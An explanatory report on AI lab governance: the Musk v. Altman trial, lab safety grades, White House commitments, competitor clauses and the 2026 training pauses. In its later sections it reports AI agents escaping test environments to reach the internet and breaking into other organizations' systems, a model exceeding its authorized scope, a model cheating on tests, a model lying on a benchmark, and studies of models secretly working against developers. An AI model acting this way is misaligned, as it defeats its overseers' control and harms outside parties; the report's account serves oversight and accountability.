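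Competition doesn't seem to explain the agreements. An ordinary confidentiality agreement is enough to protect a lab's technical secrets from rivals. OpenAI withdrew the terms within days of their exposure and went on raising record sums, so it could evidently do without them, even if public criticism by former staff might make it harder to raise money and recruit. The agreements didn't break a published safety commitment, but they do show that OpenAI's leaders sometimes put the company's interests ahead of openness when no rival was forcing them to.

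### Musk v. Altman in court

The trial opened in Oakland on April 27, 2026, before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. Musk, the first witness, presented himself as a defender of AI safety against people who wanted to profit from the technology. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI answered that he had been content with a for-profit company as long as he expected to control it. According to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026), Musk conceded that he had supported a for-profit entity but objected to it overshadowing the charity.

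Testimony also damaged Musk's own record on safety. An OpenAI employee testified that Musk had called him a "jackass" at a staff meeting for warning that a race to build human-level AI could be unsafe. By then, Musk had decided to pursue AI at Tesla.

Campbell spoke more directly about safety work than any other witness. She had joined OpenAI for its mission and watched the company turn from research toward products. Her team studied how to prepare for human-level AI. OpenAI dissolved it at the end of 2024, months after disbanding the Superalignment team. The company offered the staff other jobs, but she saw none that would let her continue her work, so she left. She doubted that OpenAI could achieve its mission without such work.

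OpenAI's lawyers asked her whether developing AI took enormous computing power, of the kind Microsoft supplied. She agreed that commercial products needed it but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Much of the disagreement about competition depends on what that mission is. OpenAI had to have Microsoft's chips if the mission is to build human-level AI before anyone else, but a smaller laboratory might have been enough if it is to make sure that such AI benefits people, whoever builds it.

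Several witnesses supported Musk's side on the question of Altman's candor. Murati said in recorded testimony that Altman told one person one thing and another "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, began his cross-examination by asking Altman whether he was completely trustworthy. Altman said, "I believe so," and acknowledged having heard business associates call him deceptive.

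Altman defended the company by testifying that only a for-profit could raise the money OpenAI needed, and that Musk had wanted to own the company and pass control to his children, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Brockman said that nobody should have "full and absolute control over OpenAI". *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* adds that he linked his journal line about how wrong it would be to "steal the non-profit" to the plan to remove Musk from the board.

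Sutskever may have been OpenAI's most useful witness, because he had helped to dismiss Altman and then publicly regretted it. He testified that the mission was "larger than the structure", and that he had turned down $6 million a year at Google to join. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reports that he estimates his stake in OpenAI is now worth about $7 billion. He took a financial risk for the mission in 2015, but he had a very large interest in the company's success when he testified.

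David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid $1,500 an hour, testified about how nonprofits normally behave. Molo asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer said no board should accept that, even if the model turned out to be safe, but his opinion doesn't establish that Altman did it. He also thought that OpenAI's nonprofit had given up a great deal in the 2023 and 2025 deals without properly valuing what it got in return.

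OpenAI's lawyer replied that the nonprofit's stake was worth about $200 billion and asked which part of its mission it couldn't afford. Schizer answered only that the nonprofit could have had more. The lawyer's point is a strong argument against the idea that commerce ruined the charity financially, but it doesn't rebut Campbell, whose team closed for reasons other than the nonprofit's lack of money.

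### The verdict and the appeal

On May 18, the nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The deadlines applied to events before August 2021, November 2021 or August 2022, depending on the claim, according to IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). The jury was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers immediately adopted its finding. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) quotes her as saying that substantial evidence supported the finding and that she had been ready to dismiss the claims on the spot.

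The jurors found that Musk had filed his claims too late, so under the verdict form they skipped the questions about OpenAI's conduct. They never decided whether its leaders had betrayed the mission, let alone why the company changed. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* describes the verdict as being about timing rather than purpose. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, accepted that the verdict left the question of the mission open, though he called the suit the work of a competitor who hadn't got his way.

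Musk promised to appeal. On May 19 his lawyers asked for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost, because he can't normally appeal while other parts of the case are pending. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese-language legal commentary that follows the case past August 10, says the judge hadn't yet granted the request and Musk hadn't filed a notice of appeal. News stories about his company's appeal to the Ninth Circuit concern a separate suit over trade secrets.

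The antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims remain. In July the presiding judge appointed R. David Proctor, a retired judge, as mediator, according to NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator*. The presiding judge has expressed doubt about the antitrust claims because of the "fierce competition" in AI. A settlement could end the case without any court examining OpenAI's reasons for changing.

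### How far to trust the record

Sworn testimony and Brockman's journal deserve more weight than a company's blog posts, because witnesses risk prosecution if they lie under oath and Brockman didn't write his journal for the public. In it, he recorded doubts about the nonprofit that he left out of the email he sent Musk nearly three months later.

But each side chose what to quote. Musk's filing included Brockman's conclusion that "we truly want the b-corp" but left out his next thoughts, that he wanted to get back to work and wasn't sure how to get there. OpenAI published longer passages, with its own commentary and at least one cut. The judge thought some readings of the notes might be innocuous, while another would support Musk's claim of fraud, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Are diary entries of Greg Brockman for OpenAI Elon Musk's best evidence* (2026). The Republic reports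 that she cited the diary when she explained why she let the case go to trial.

Because Musk's lawsuit alleged betrayal, his lawyers also had to show that particular people were responsible. They searched the files for signs of greed and deceit, and had little reason to look for evidence that any leader would have done the same. OpenAI's lawyers did have a reason to stress the cost of computing. Neither side had much interest in showing how investors and staff decide which leaders keep their jobs, although the events of November 2023 may be the industry's best example.

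The court heard little about the dangers of AI. Gonzalez Rogers made clear early on that she didn't want the trial to become a debate about them, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reports. She wouldn't let the AI researcher Stuart Russell use the word "extinction" before the jury. The transcript is therefore a better source on who trusted whom than on whether OpenAI handled a given model safely.

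Former insiders have their own interests. Toner and McCauley lost their board seats, Leike went to Anthropic, and Sutskever and Murati have each founded an AI company. The directors' accounts of Altman agree, which makes them more credible, but they aren't fully independent, because Sutskever took his concerns to Toner before the board acted. *The OpenAI Files*, an online archive published in June 2025, collects many documents and complaints about OpenAI's leadership. It has a similar limitation, because the two groups that selected the material, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, campaign for stricter oversight of the company.

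The exit agreements created a bias in the other direction. Until May 2024, former employees who criticized OpenAI risked losing equity that could be worth millions, which is partly why Kahn's sources spoke anonymously. Silence from people who left before then is therefore poor evidence that they had no complaints.

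## Comparisons between labs in the same market

Emails, testimony and public explanations show how people at one lab reached a decision, but not what other people would have done in their place. The closest available test is to compare labs that compete for the same customers, researchers and chips. The more their decisions depend on market pressure, the more alike these labs should behave.

### The AI Safety Index

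The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has published such grades since 2024. Its staff gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026, from company documents, press reports, safety benchmarks and a survey. They sorted it under 37 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks, current harms and governance.

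Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew best. They used a written scale of absolute standards, but each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each area, then averaged the six areas. The table shows the five American labs, with the 2024 grades as the United Nations University reported them.

| Lab | December 2024 | December 2025 | July 2026 | July 2026 score (maximum 4.3) |
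|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | D+ | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | F | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| xAI | D− | D | F | 0.65 |

The other four companies were Z.ai (0.88), Alibaba Cloud (0.87) and DeepSeek (0.47) from China, and Mistral (0.33) from France. Between the last two editions, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Google DeepMind has ranked below OpenAI since the summer of 2025, when Hardin (2025) announced the change for the Future of Life Institute in *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review*. In early December 2026, the institute still listed the July edition as its newest.

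Some of these grade changes mean little. OpenAI's score is 0.02 below the boundary for a C+, and one passage of the index still lists its grade as a C+. xAI's grade fell further, but the institute had added two indicators, on major incidents and military use, and xAI didn't answer the survey this time. The reviewers also gave xAI a failing grade on current harms, citing reports that people had used its chatbot Grok to make sexual images of minors.

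The grades measure the quality of a company's practices, not whether it has kept its commitments. A lab can raise its grade by publishing more, even if it also weakens its commitments. Four of the five American labs (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) have better grades than in 2024, but the institute found that all four had weakened or voided their pledges to pause if their models came close to a danger threshold.

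Critics can also question the graders. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several reviewers share its fears. The indicators include whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, and whether it answered the institute's survey. Mistral objected that the method penalizes companies whose customers can download a model and add their own safeguards.

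These objections matter more for the gap between Mistral's and Anthropic's grades than for the finding about pause pledges, which readers can check against the policies. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the seven reviewers disagreed.

### The promises to the White House

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept the eight promises they made to the Biden administration. Fifteen of the companies signed in 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. xAI, which never signed, was not scored.

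They split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the official text. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three: cybersecurity for the weights, a program to detect insider threats, and limits on which employees have access. A company earned a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on 363 of the 480 judgments, and the whole team settled the rest.

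Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each.

The frontier labs scored close together, with OpenAI earning 25 of the 30 points, Anthropic 24, Google 23 and Meta 20. The two scorers initially disagreed on about seven indicators per company, so we can infer almost nothing from the order of the top three.

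The gap is wider between the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, which averaged 74%, and the other ten companies, which averaged 41%. This seems to count against the idea that fierce competition erodes promises, because the Forum includes the labs in the closest race. But its members are also large developers with more staff to write such documents. Wang and colleagues also credited companies with sharing information about risks largely because they belonged to the Forum, which raised the members' scores.

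The results for individual promises say more about motives. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which, as Wang and colleagues remark, the market clearly rewards. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams. On protecting model weights, 11 companies scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper elsewhere gives 22.9%, but with 11 zeros and no company above two-thirds, the average can't exceed 21%.)

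A score of zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept a promise, which doesn't prove that the company broke it. Only one of the eight promises was about publishing anything, so a company could have kept the others without making the evidence public. Companies also have good reason to keep some security measures secret, and several signatories hardly develop models of their own.

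The scoring can also be too generous, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for a useful step even if the company also did something that worked against it. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. OpenAI came first in a period when it disbanded a team it had promised a fifth of its computing power. That pledge wasn't among the eight, though OpenAI didn't earn the point for empowering its trust and safety teams.

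A lab's rank also depends on what researchers choose to measure. *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (Exame, 2026) describes a yearly index of how much companies disclose about their models. IBM, which scored 53% on the White House promises, got 95 out of 100 on this index, while xAI got 14. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the researchers had changed some criteria and added new companies, so the fall may exaggerate any real decline in openness.

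Tests of the models themselves give different results again. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated to get a good score in 62.8% of one set of tests, compared with 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. But two other Google models were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in a text. These tests measure how models behave, which can differ a good deal from how well a company keeps its promises.

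### Which policies depend on rivals

Anthropic had a narrow competitor clause in 2023, a broader one from October 2024, and Appendix A from February 2026. OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. According to the institute's summary, the safeguards OpenAI requires depend partly on "baseline risks from non-OpenAI deployments". OpenAI may adjust them if the overall risk of severe harm doesn't rise, it publicly acknowledges the change, and its own safeguards remain more protective than other labs'.

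The table compares this with the other labs' policies, mostly using the institute's summaries. Each date is for the policy version listed, so some passages may be older.

| Lab | Version | How rivals' conduct matters |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2024 | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival has passed, or will soon pass, a threshold without equivalent protection |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards, on three conditions |
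| xAI | August 2025 | No condition about rivals, but xAI may weigh a model's benefits against the risks that a benchmark reveals |
| Google DeepMind | April 2026 | Recommended security levels, which in one reviewer's view don't strictly apply if rivals lack similar practices |
| Meta | April 2026 | One route to the highest risk class requires that a model could "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack |

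Meta's policy makes allowance for rivals less openly than OpenAI's does. If a rival has already released a model that gives attackers the same help, Meta's model no longer uniquely enables the attack, and Meta may be able to put it in a lower class. Meta also says it may re-evaluate its safeguards as "industry practices evolve". xAI's policy never mentions rivals, but it isn't necessarily stricter, because the company has kept so much discretion that it appears not to need a competitor clause to go ahead whatever its rivals do.

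OpenAI's clause came about six months after Anthropic's broader one, but other details fit poorly with the idea that OpenAI copied a rival that had given itself more freedom. Anthropic, which many people considered the most careful lab, wrote its broader clause three months before DeepSeek's R1 alarmed the industry. OpenAI's clause also has its own conditions, and Meta reaches a similar result by a different method. The labs may share a source, since in 2023 METR had suggested an exception for careless rivals.

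Convenience explains the clauses at least as well as competitive pressure does. Adding one has almost no downside for a lab and gives it a way out that it may never use, so a leader who felt no pressure would probably want one too. A lab that named a rival, lowered a particular safeguard and published the comparison would provide much better evidence of pressure. OpenAI's conditions would require it to at least acknowledge such a change publicly.

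The clauses change how competition works, whatever the motive for writing them. OpenAI must remain more protective than the rival it responds to, so two labs with the same clause can't keep weakening their safeguards in response to each other. But one careless leader at a third lab could give every other lab a reason to relax its safeguards. If a lab has five rivals, and each independently has a 20% chance (an invented figure) of releasing a dangerous model with poor safeguards in a given year, the chance that at least one will do so is 67%.

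### Google, Meta and xAI

In February 2025 Google dropped its pledges not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Its executives cited global competition for leadership in AI. Google could have afforded to forgo military contracts because of its advertising income, so the pledges didn't threaten its place at the frontier. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reversed earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026. A political climate friendlier to military work, and the money that came with it, may have influenced all four companies.

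Google was also late with safety documents. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published the model's documentation weeks later. A similar dispute followed in February 2026 over an upgraded mode called Deep Think. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after "a material increase in performance", and Deep Think scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%.

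A spokesperson told the Midas Project that the old evaluations still applied because Deep Think ran on the older model, and later added that Google had done further safety tests. A week after the upgrade, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro all along. Competition can explain why Google hurried to launch, but it doesn't explain well why Google didn't publish the tests it said it had already done.

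Meta revised its safety framework in July 2025 and issued a longer one in April 2026. The new framework covers loss of control over AI and commits Meta to publishing a risk report for each frontier model it releases. But the chief AI officer approves releases, and the framework gives the board no stated power over them. It also has no numerical test for when a model is too helpful with chemical or biological weapons. Meta's grade rose in the same edition in which reviewers said the company had backslid on pausing.

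Investors can't outvote Mark Zuckerberg, and advertising pays for Meta's models, so neither fear of losing his job nor a shortage of cash explains the weaker pledge well. He may have weakened it to catch up with the leading labs. That would be a response to competition, but Meta could have afforded to develop its models more slowly.

Elon Musk signed the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 open letter, which called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. He founded xAI the same year. The company's first safety framework, in February 2025, was mostly placeholders, and the full version was six months late.

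That version contained an unusually clear rule that xAI would not release a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. One week later, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher responds that loss of control is arguably a greater danger with models that act on their own, as coding models often do. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%.

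Musk could sign the letter and still build AI after nobody else paused without being a hypocrite, because the letter asked all labs to stop together and he may have seen no point in pausing alone. That belief can't explain xAI's late framework. It is a better excuse for releasing the coding model, which xAI would otherwise have had to hold back while its rivals sold theirs. But xAI had chosen the limit itself only a week earlier, knowing who its rivals were.

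### Where the labs differ and where they agree

The American labs differ most on practices that hardly slow a company down. Of the five, only Anthropic and OpenAI publish their whistleblower policies. Anthropic has committed to having an outside party check, about once a year, whether it followed the main procedures in its safety policy. The institute found no audit of any kind in the frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. xAI was also the only one of the five that did not answer the institute's 35 questions.

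It is hard to blame the market for these gaps, because Anthropic does all of these things and remains one of the leading labs. Its rivals could presumably do them too, but someone at each of them decided not to or never gave it much thought.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have different founders, owners and sources of money, but all four weakened the promise that would most hurt their competitive position, to stop even if others carry on. xAI had little to weaken, because the institute found no procedure there that connects a crossed threshold to a decision about release. If competition only limits promises that would put a lab at a serious disadvantage, we would expect labs to differ widely on practices that barely slow them down and to move in the same direction on this one, as they have.

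Labs could also act alike because their beliefs changed in the same way. Holden Karnofsky has argued publicly that a lab achieves little by pausing alone, and safety staff at different labs read the same essays and sometimes move between labs. Growing capabilities also brought all the labs closer to their thresholds at about the same time.

California law is another possible cause. Its fines for ignoring a published framework would give lawyers at every company a reason to soften firm promises, even without rivals. This might help explain the changes of 2026, but it can't explain OpenAI's clause, which is older than the law.

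### What else could explain the spread

Labs in the same market hold different competitive positions. The three labs with the highest grades also build some of the strongest models, and in one version of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, the weaker teams take greater risks. Competition alone could therefore make labs behave differently, which weakens the spread in grades as evidence against the competition explanation. Meta is a partial exception, since its grade improved while it was trying to catch up.

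Commercial incentives may also encourage caution. Careful testing may help a lab build products that large customers trust, or a reputation for safety may attract good researchers. Anthropic's caution could therefore reflect its market niche as well as its leaders' values.

Google DeepMind and Meta, whose AI work is funded by a parent advertising company, score worse on both measures than OpenAI and Anthropic, which depend on outside investors. They average 1.67 on the July index, compared with 2.47 for the other two, and 72% on the White House promises, compared with 82%. If dependence on outside investors were the main cause of poor safety practices, the order should be reversed. Outside investors may still push a lab toward risk, but something else outweighs their influence in these scores.

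National law affects comparisons between labs in different countries. The institute attributes the Chinese companies' grades largely to their government's rules, and it gave its reviewers a guide to those rules. Mistral came last although it is based in the European Union, which has some of the strictest AI laws. The five American labs work under broadly the same laws, so differences in national law can't account for the gap between Anthropic's 2.66 and xAI's 0.65.

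The hardest problem with these comparisons is that leaders were not randomly assigned to labs. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build a company they preferred, and hired people who shared their concerns. Musk created xAI after failing to get control of OpenAI. A difference in behavior between two labs therefore combines the effects of the leader, the staff who chose to join, the legal structure and the customers, so we can't use it to infer how xAI would behave if Dario Amodei ran it.

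Public grades may also affect the companies that receive them. The Future of Life Institute says it wants to create reputational pressure that counters the rewards for putting profit first. Its chair, Max Tegmark, who has an interest in the survey being seen as influential, told Axios that it already influences discussions inside the companies. If he is right, some labs will improve whatever the institute measures, and the grades will become a less reliable guide to everything else.

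### What a handful of labs can show

Five companies are too few to separate these influences statistically. Anthropic and OpenAI took the top two places among the five American labs in July, and both are public benefit corporations in which a nonprofit or a group of trustees has a say over the board. This is weak evidence that the structure makes labs safer, because two labs picked at random from the five would have a 10% chance of being the top pair. A researcher who tries several traits will probably find one that fits the ranking.

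Adding the Chinese and French companies makes the sample larger but introduces differences in law, language and resources. Repeating the index every six months adds little information because the same few companies appear each time. Each lab also knew what the others were doing, so the four weakened pledges aren't independent observations.

Even a small sample can refute a universal claim, because one counterexample is enough. Anthropic has accepted outside reviews and stayed at the frontier, which refutes the claim that no lab can do both. The comparison has no such counterexample for promises to pause even if competitors don't. None of the four labs that made this promise has kept it at full strength, so we can't tell from their records whether a lab that did would have fallen behind.

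## Pauses and withheld releases in 2026

In 2026 several AI labs stopped work while their rivals carried on, which they would not have done if competition dictated everything labs do. OpenAI twice paused training of its most capable models, Anthropic delayed training its next model, and both companies and Meta withheld models from release. Most of these steps followed a series of incidents in which the labs' own AI agents escaped from test environments or broke into other organizations' systems.

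These cases show that labs have some discretion, but a stop of a few days doesn't show that they have much. How much discretion a stop shows depends on how long it lasted, what the lab kept doing in the meantime, and whether the lab was protecting the public or itself.

### OpenAI's summer slowdown

On August 7, OpenAI said it would slow the development of Astra because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required the slowdown until the right safeguards were in place, and that this might be the first such commitment by a frontier lab over cyber risks.

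Eleven days later, the company disclosed a wider pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI meant to release. In this stage of training, a model earns rewards for completing tasks. The company gave no dates, but the pause probably began in late July. An Axios article about the July petition had already quoted Altman as saying that the hack of another company forced OpenAI to pause training.

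OpenAI held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on August 28. If that hold began when OpenAI disclosed the hack on July 21, it lasted 38 days. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company carried on with smaller training runs and its products in the meantime. Musk's company, a rival, released Grok 4.6 on August 12, before OpenAI restarted its run, according to 9to5Mac.

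Experts told Fortune that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the hack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, a small sum for such a company. The delay to its research may have cost far more. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" but gave no figure. Its new monitoring system is a lasting expense, because it needs roughly 20% as much computing power as the model use it checks.

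OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 27 days after announcing the slowdown. The model came from the company's largest training run yet, which used more than 100,000 processors, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Outsiders don't know when OpenAI would otherwise have released it, so they can't measure the delay.

No lab has come closer than OpenAI to keeping a promise to stop while its rivals carried on. OpenAI's framework has a competitor clause, but the company cited its own safeguards to justify the eventual release and didn't mention what rivals were doing. Still, it had delayed only parts of Astra's development and was rewriting the framework at the time.

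### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI stopped again on September 20, this time pausing reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and some found ways to reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that it barred internet access before restarting on October 1. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days into the pause, according to Tech Trenches' dates.

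On September 28, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI gave up sales and time, though perhaps not for long, since iAfrica's report on an outside tracker of AI models already refers to a GPT-6.2 Astra.

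All of these steps also served OpenAI's own interests. Most companies would stop a process that had just led to a break-in at another firm, if only because their own systems and legal position were at risk. Customers also may not want to buy an agent that exceeds its instructions. The pauses show that OpenAI could tolerate stopping for a few weeks, but they are weaker evidence that its leaders would give up much only for the public's benefit.

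### Anthropic and Meta in the same weeks

On August 14, Anthropic published a 186-page report and said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the report's safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* points out that this reversed the usual roles, because people had thought of Anthropic as the more cautious company.

Anthropic and OpenAI differed less than it seemed. On August 31, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (simulated settings in which models practice tasks) for several weeks. This probably disrupted Anthropic less than holding its largest run disrupted OpenAI. OpenAI released Astra three days after the announcement.

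Meta delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns. Mark Zuckerberg mentioned the delay on September 15 while suggesting that the industry didn't need a joint slowdown, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. It is unclear how long Meta waited or what the delay cost. The delay suggests that a lab can hold back a model without an agreement between labs, but the example is also convenient for anyone who opposes such an agreement.

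### What one lab can do alone

The signatories of July's "Pacing the Frontier" petition said that no lab could slow down alone. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, so the claim came partly from a company that benefits if people believe it. Within weeks, OpenAI disclosed a pause of its own, four days after its main rival said it did not need to pause.

The signatories presumably meant a slowdown long enough to change the course of AI development. That would hurt a lab's competitive position far more than a short pause, because the leading labs are so close together. A lab that is three months ahead loses about 15% of its lead if it stops for two weeks and nearly half if it stops for six. If it stops for six months, it ends up three months behind. The 2026 pauses therefore refute the petition's claim only as it applies to short pauses.

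Some people inside the labs thought short pauses were not enough. On September 6, three days after Astra's release, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes him and Jacob Coxon, a researcher who was leaving Anthropic and said of Anthropic and OpenAI that "neither company is acting responsibly".

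### Nine hours on September 12

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. He thought an extra year or two would now be valuable because researchers could study models that deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each lab would admit embedded evaluators, outside specialists with nearly the same access as employees. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development. Finally, governments would try to bring in authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. Amodei said that some forms of coordination between companies were legally difficult and would need government support.

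The table combines Berkowitz's account of that day with details from Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

| Leader | What he said | What he committed his company to |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, 10 a.m. | Labs must slow the pace at which they improve their models | Embedded evaluators |
| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI, an hour later | "Dario is right"; he later added that research itself was unlikely to slow | Nothing specific |
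| Sam Altman, OpenAI, 12:30 p.m. | He agreed on the need to pace the frontier | Embedded evaluators |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind, 7 p.m. | The direction was right, but the details needed work | Nothing specific |

None of these promises slows anyone down, and the replies contained no limits for evaluators to check. Altman had taken a more costly step the day before, when he told Fortune that OpenAI wouldn't go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. That meant giving up a large source of capital, at least temporarily, though OpenAI could still raise money privately.

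The day's events support part of Katja Grace's argument that a few powerful people could coordinate if they tried. Four rivals had endorsed the same idea by the end of the evening, and Altman matched Amodei's only firm promise within two and a half hours. Leaders who say their rivals would never agree to anything now have to explain this quick agreement.

But they agreed on the easiest part. None of the four publicly offered the others a specific pause to accept or refuse, so nobody found out what would stop a real pact. The antitrust suit that followed nine days later gave them another reason to avoid one.

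Governments offered little support for a slowdown. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said a few days earlier, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that after the essay came out, President Trump rejected a slowdown and China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know the whole thing was a bid for "regulatory capture" or an election stunt. OpenAI paused eight days later because of a new incident, not the dare. By late October, Anthropic had decided to delay its next model.

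### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NDTV Profit lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It sets no limit on the pace of development. Trump called it morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court.

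Under the accord, xAI, Google and Meta accepted some outside review, which their leaders hadn't promised on September 12. But its terms were weaker than what Amodei and Altman had promised. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a republished CNBC report, quotes the accord as encouraging companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". An auditor can fit that description without access to anything an ordinary employee sees.

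### What became of the embedded evaluators

Six days after the essay, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said that Accenture would do the work through its AI business, Faculty, and that both companies expected to spend at least $1 billion on such work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

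Accenture already had a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

The labs and the evaluators then argued about publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". But as late as October 5, both labs were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, two people told Reuters (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, The Indian Express). Anthropic said this did not describe all its talks. It said evaluators it had worked with before would decide what to publish, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information.

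On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work with employee-like access and would publish its results. METR has no consulting business to protect, so this was a better test of the promise than the Accenture deal. Within weeks METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had a year earlier. METR published this finding even though it was awkward for a company whose leader was calling for a slower pace.

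OpenAI moved more slowly. That autumn it dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the dismissed employees said former colleagues had become afraid to speak. That would make embedded evaluation much less useful, because evaluators learn a good deal from staff.

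On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove findings because they are unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

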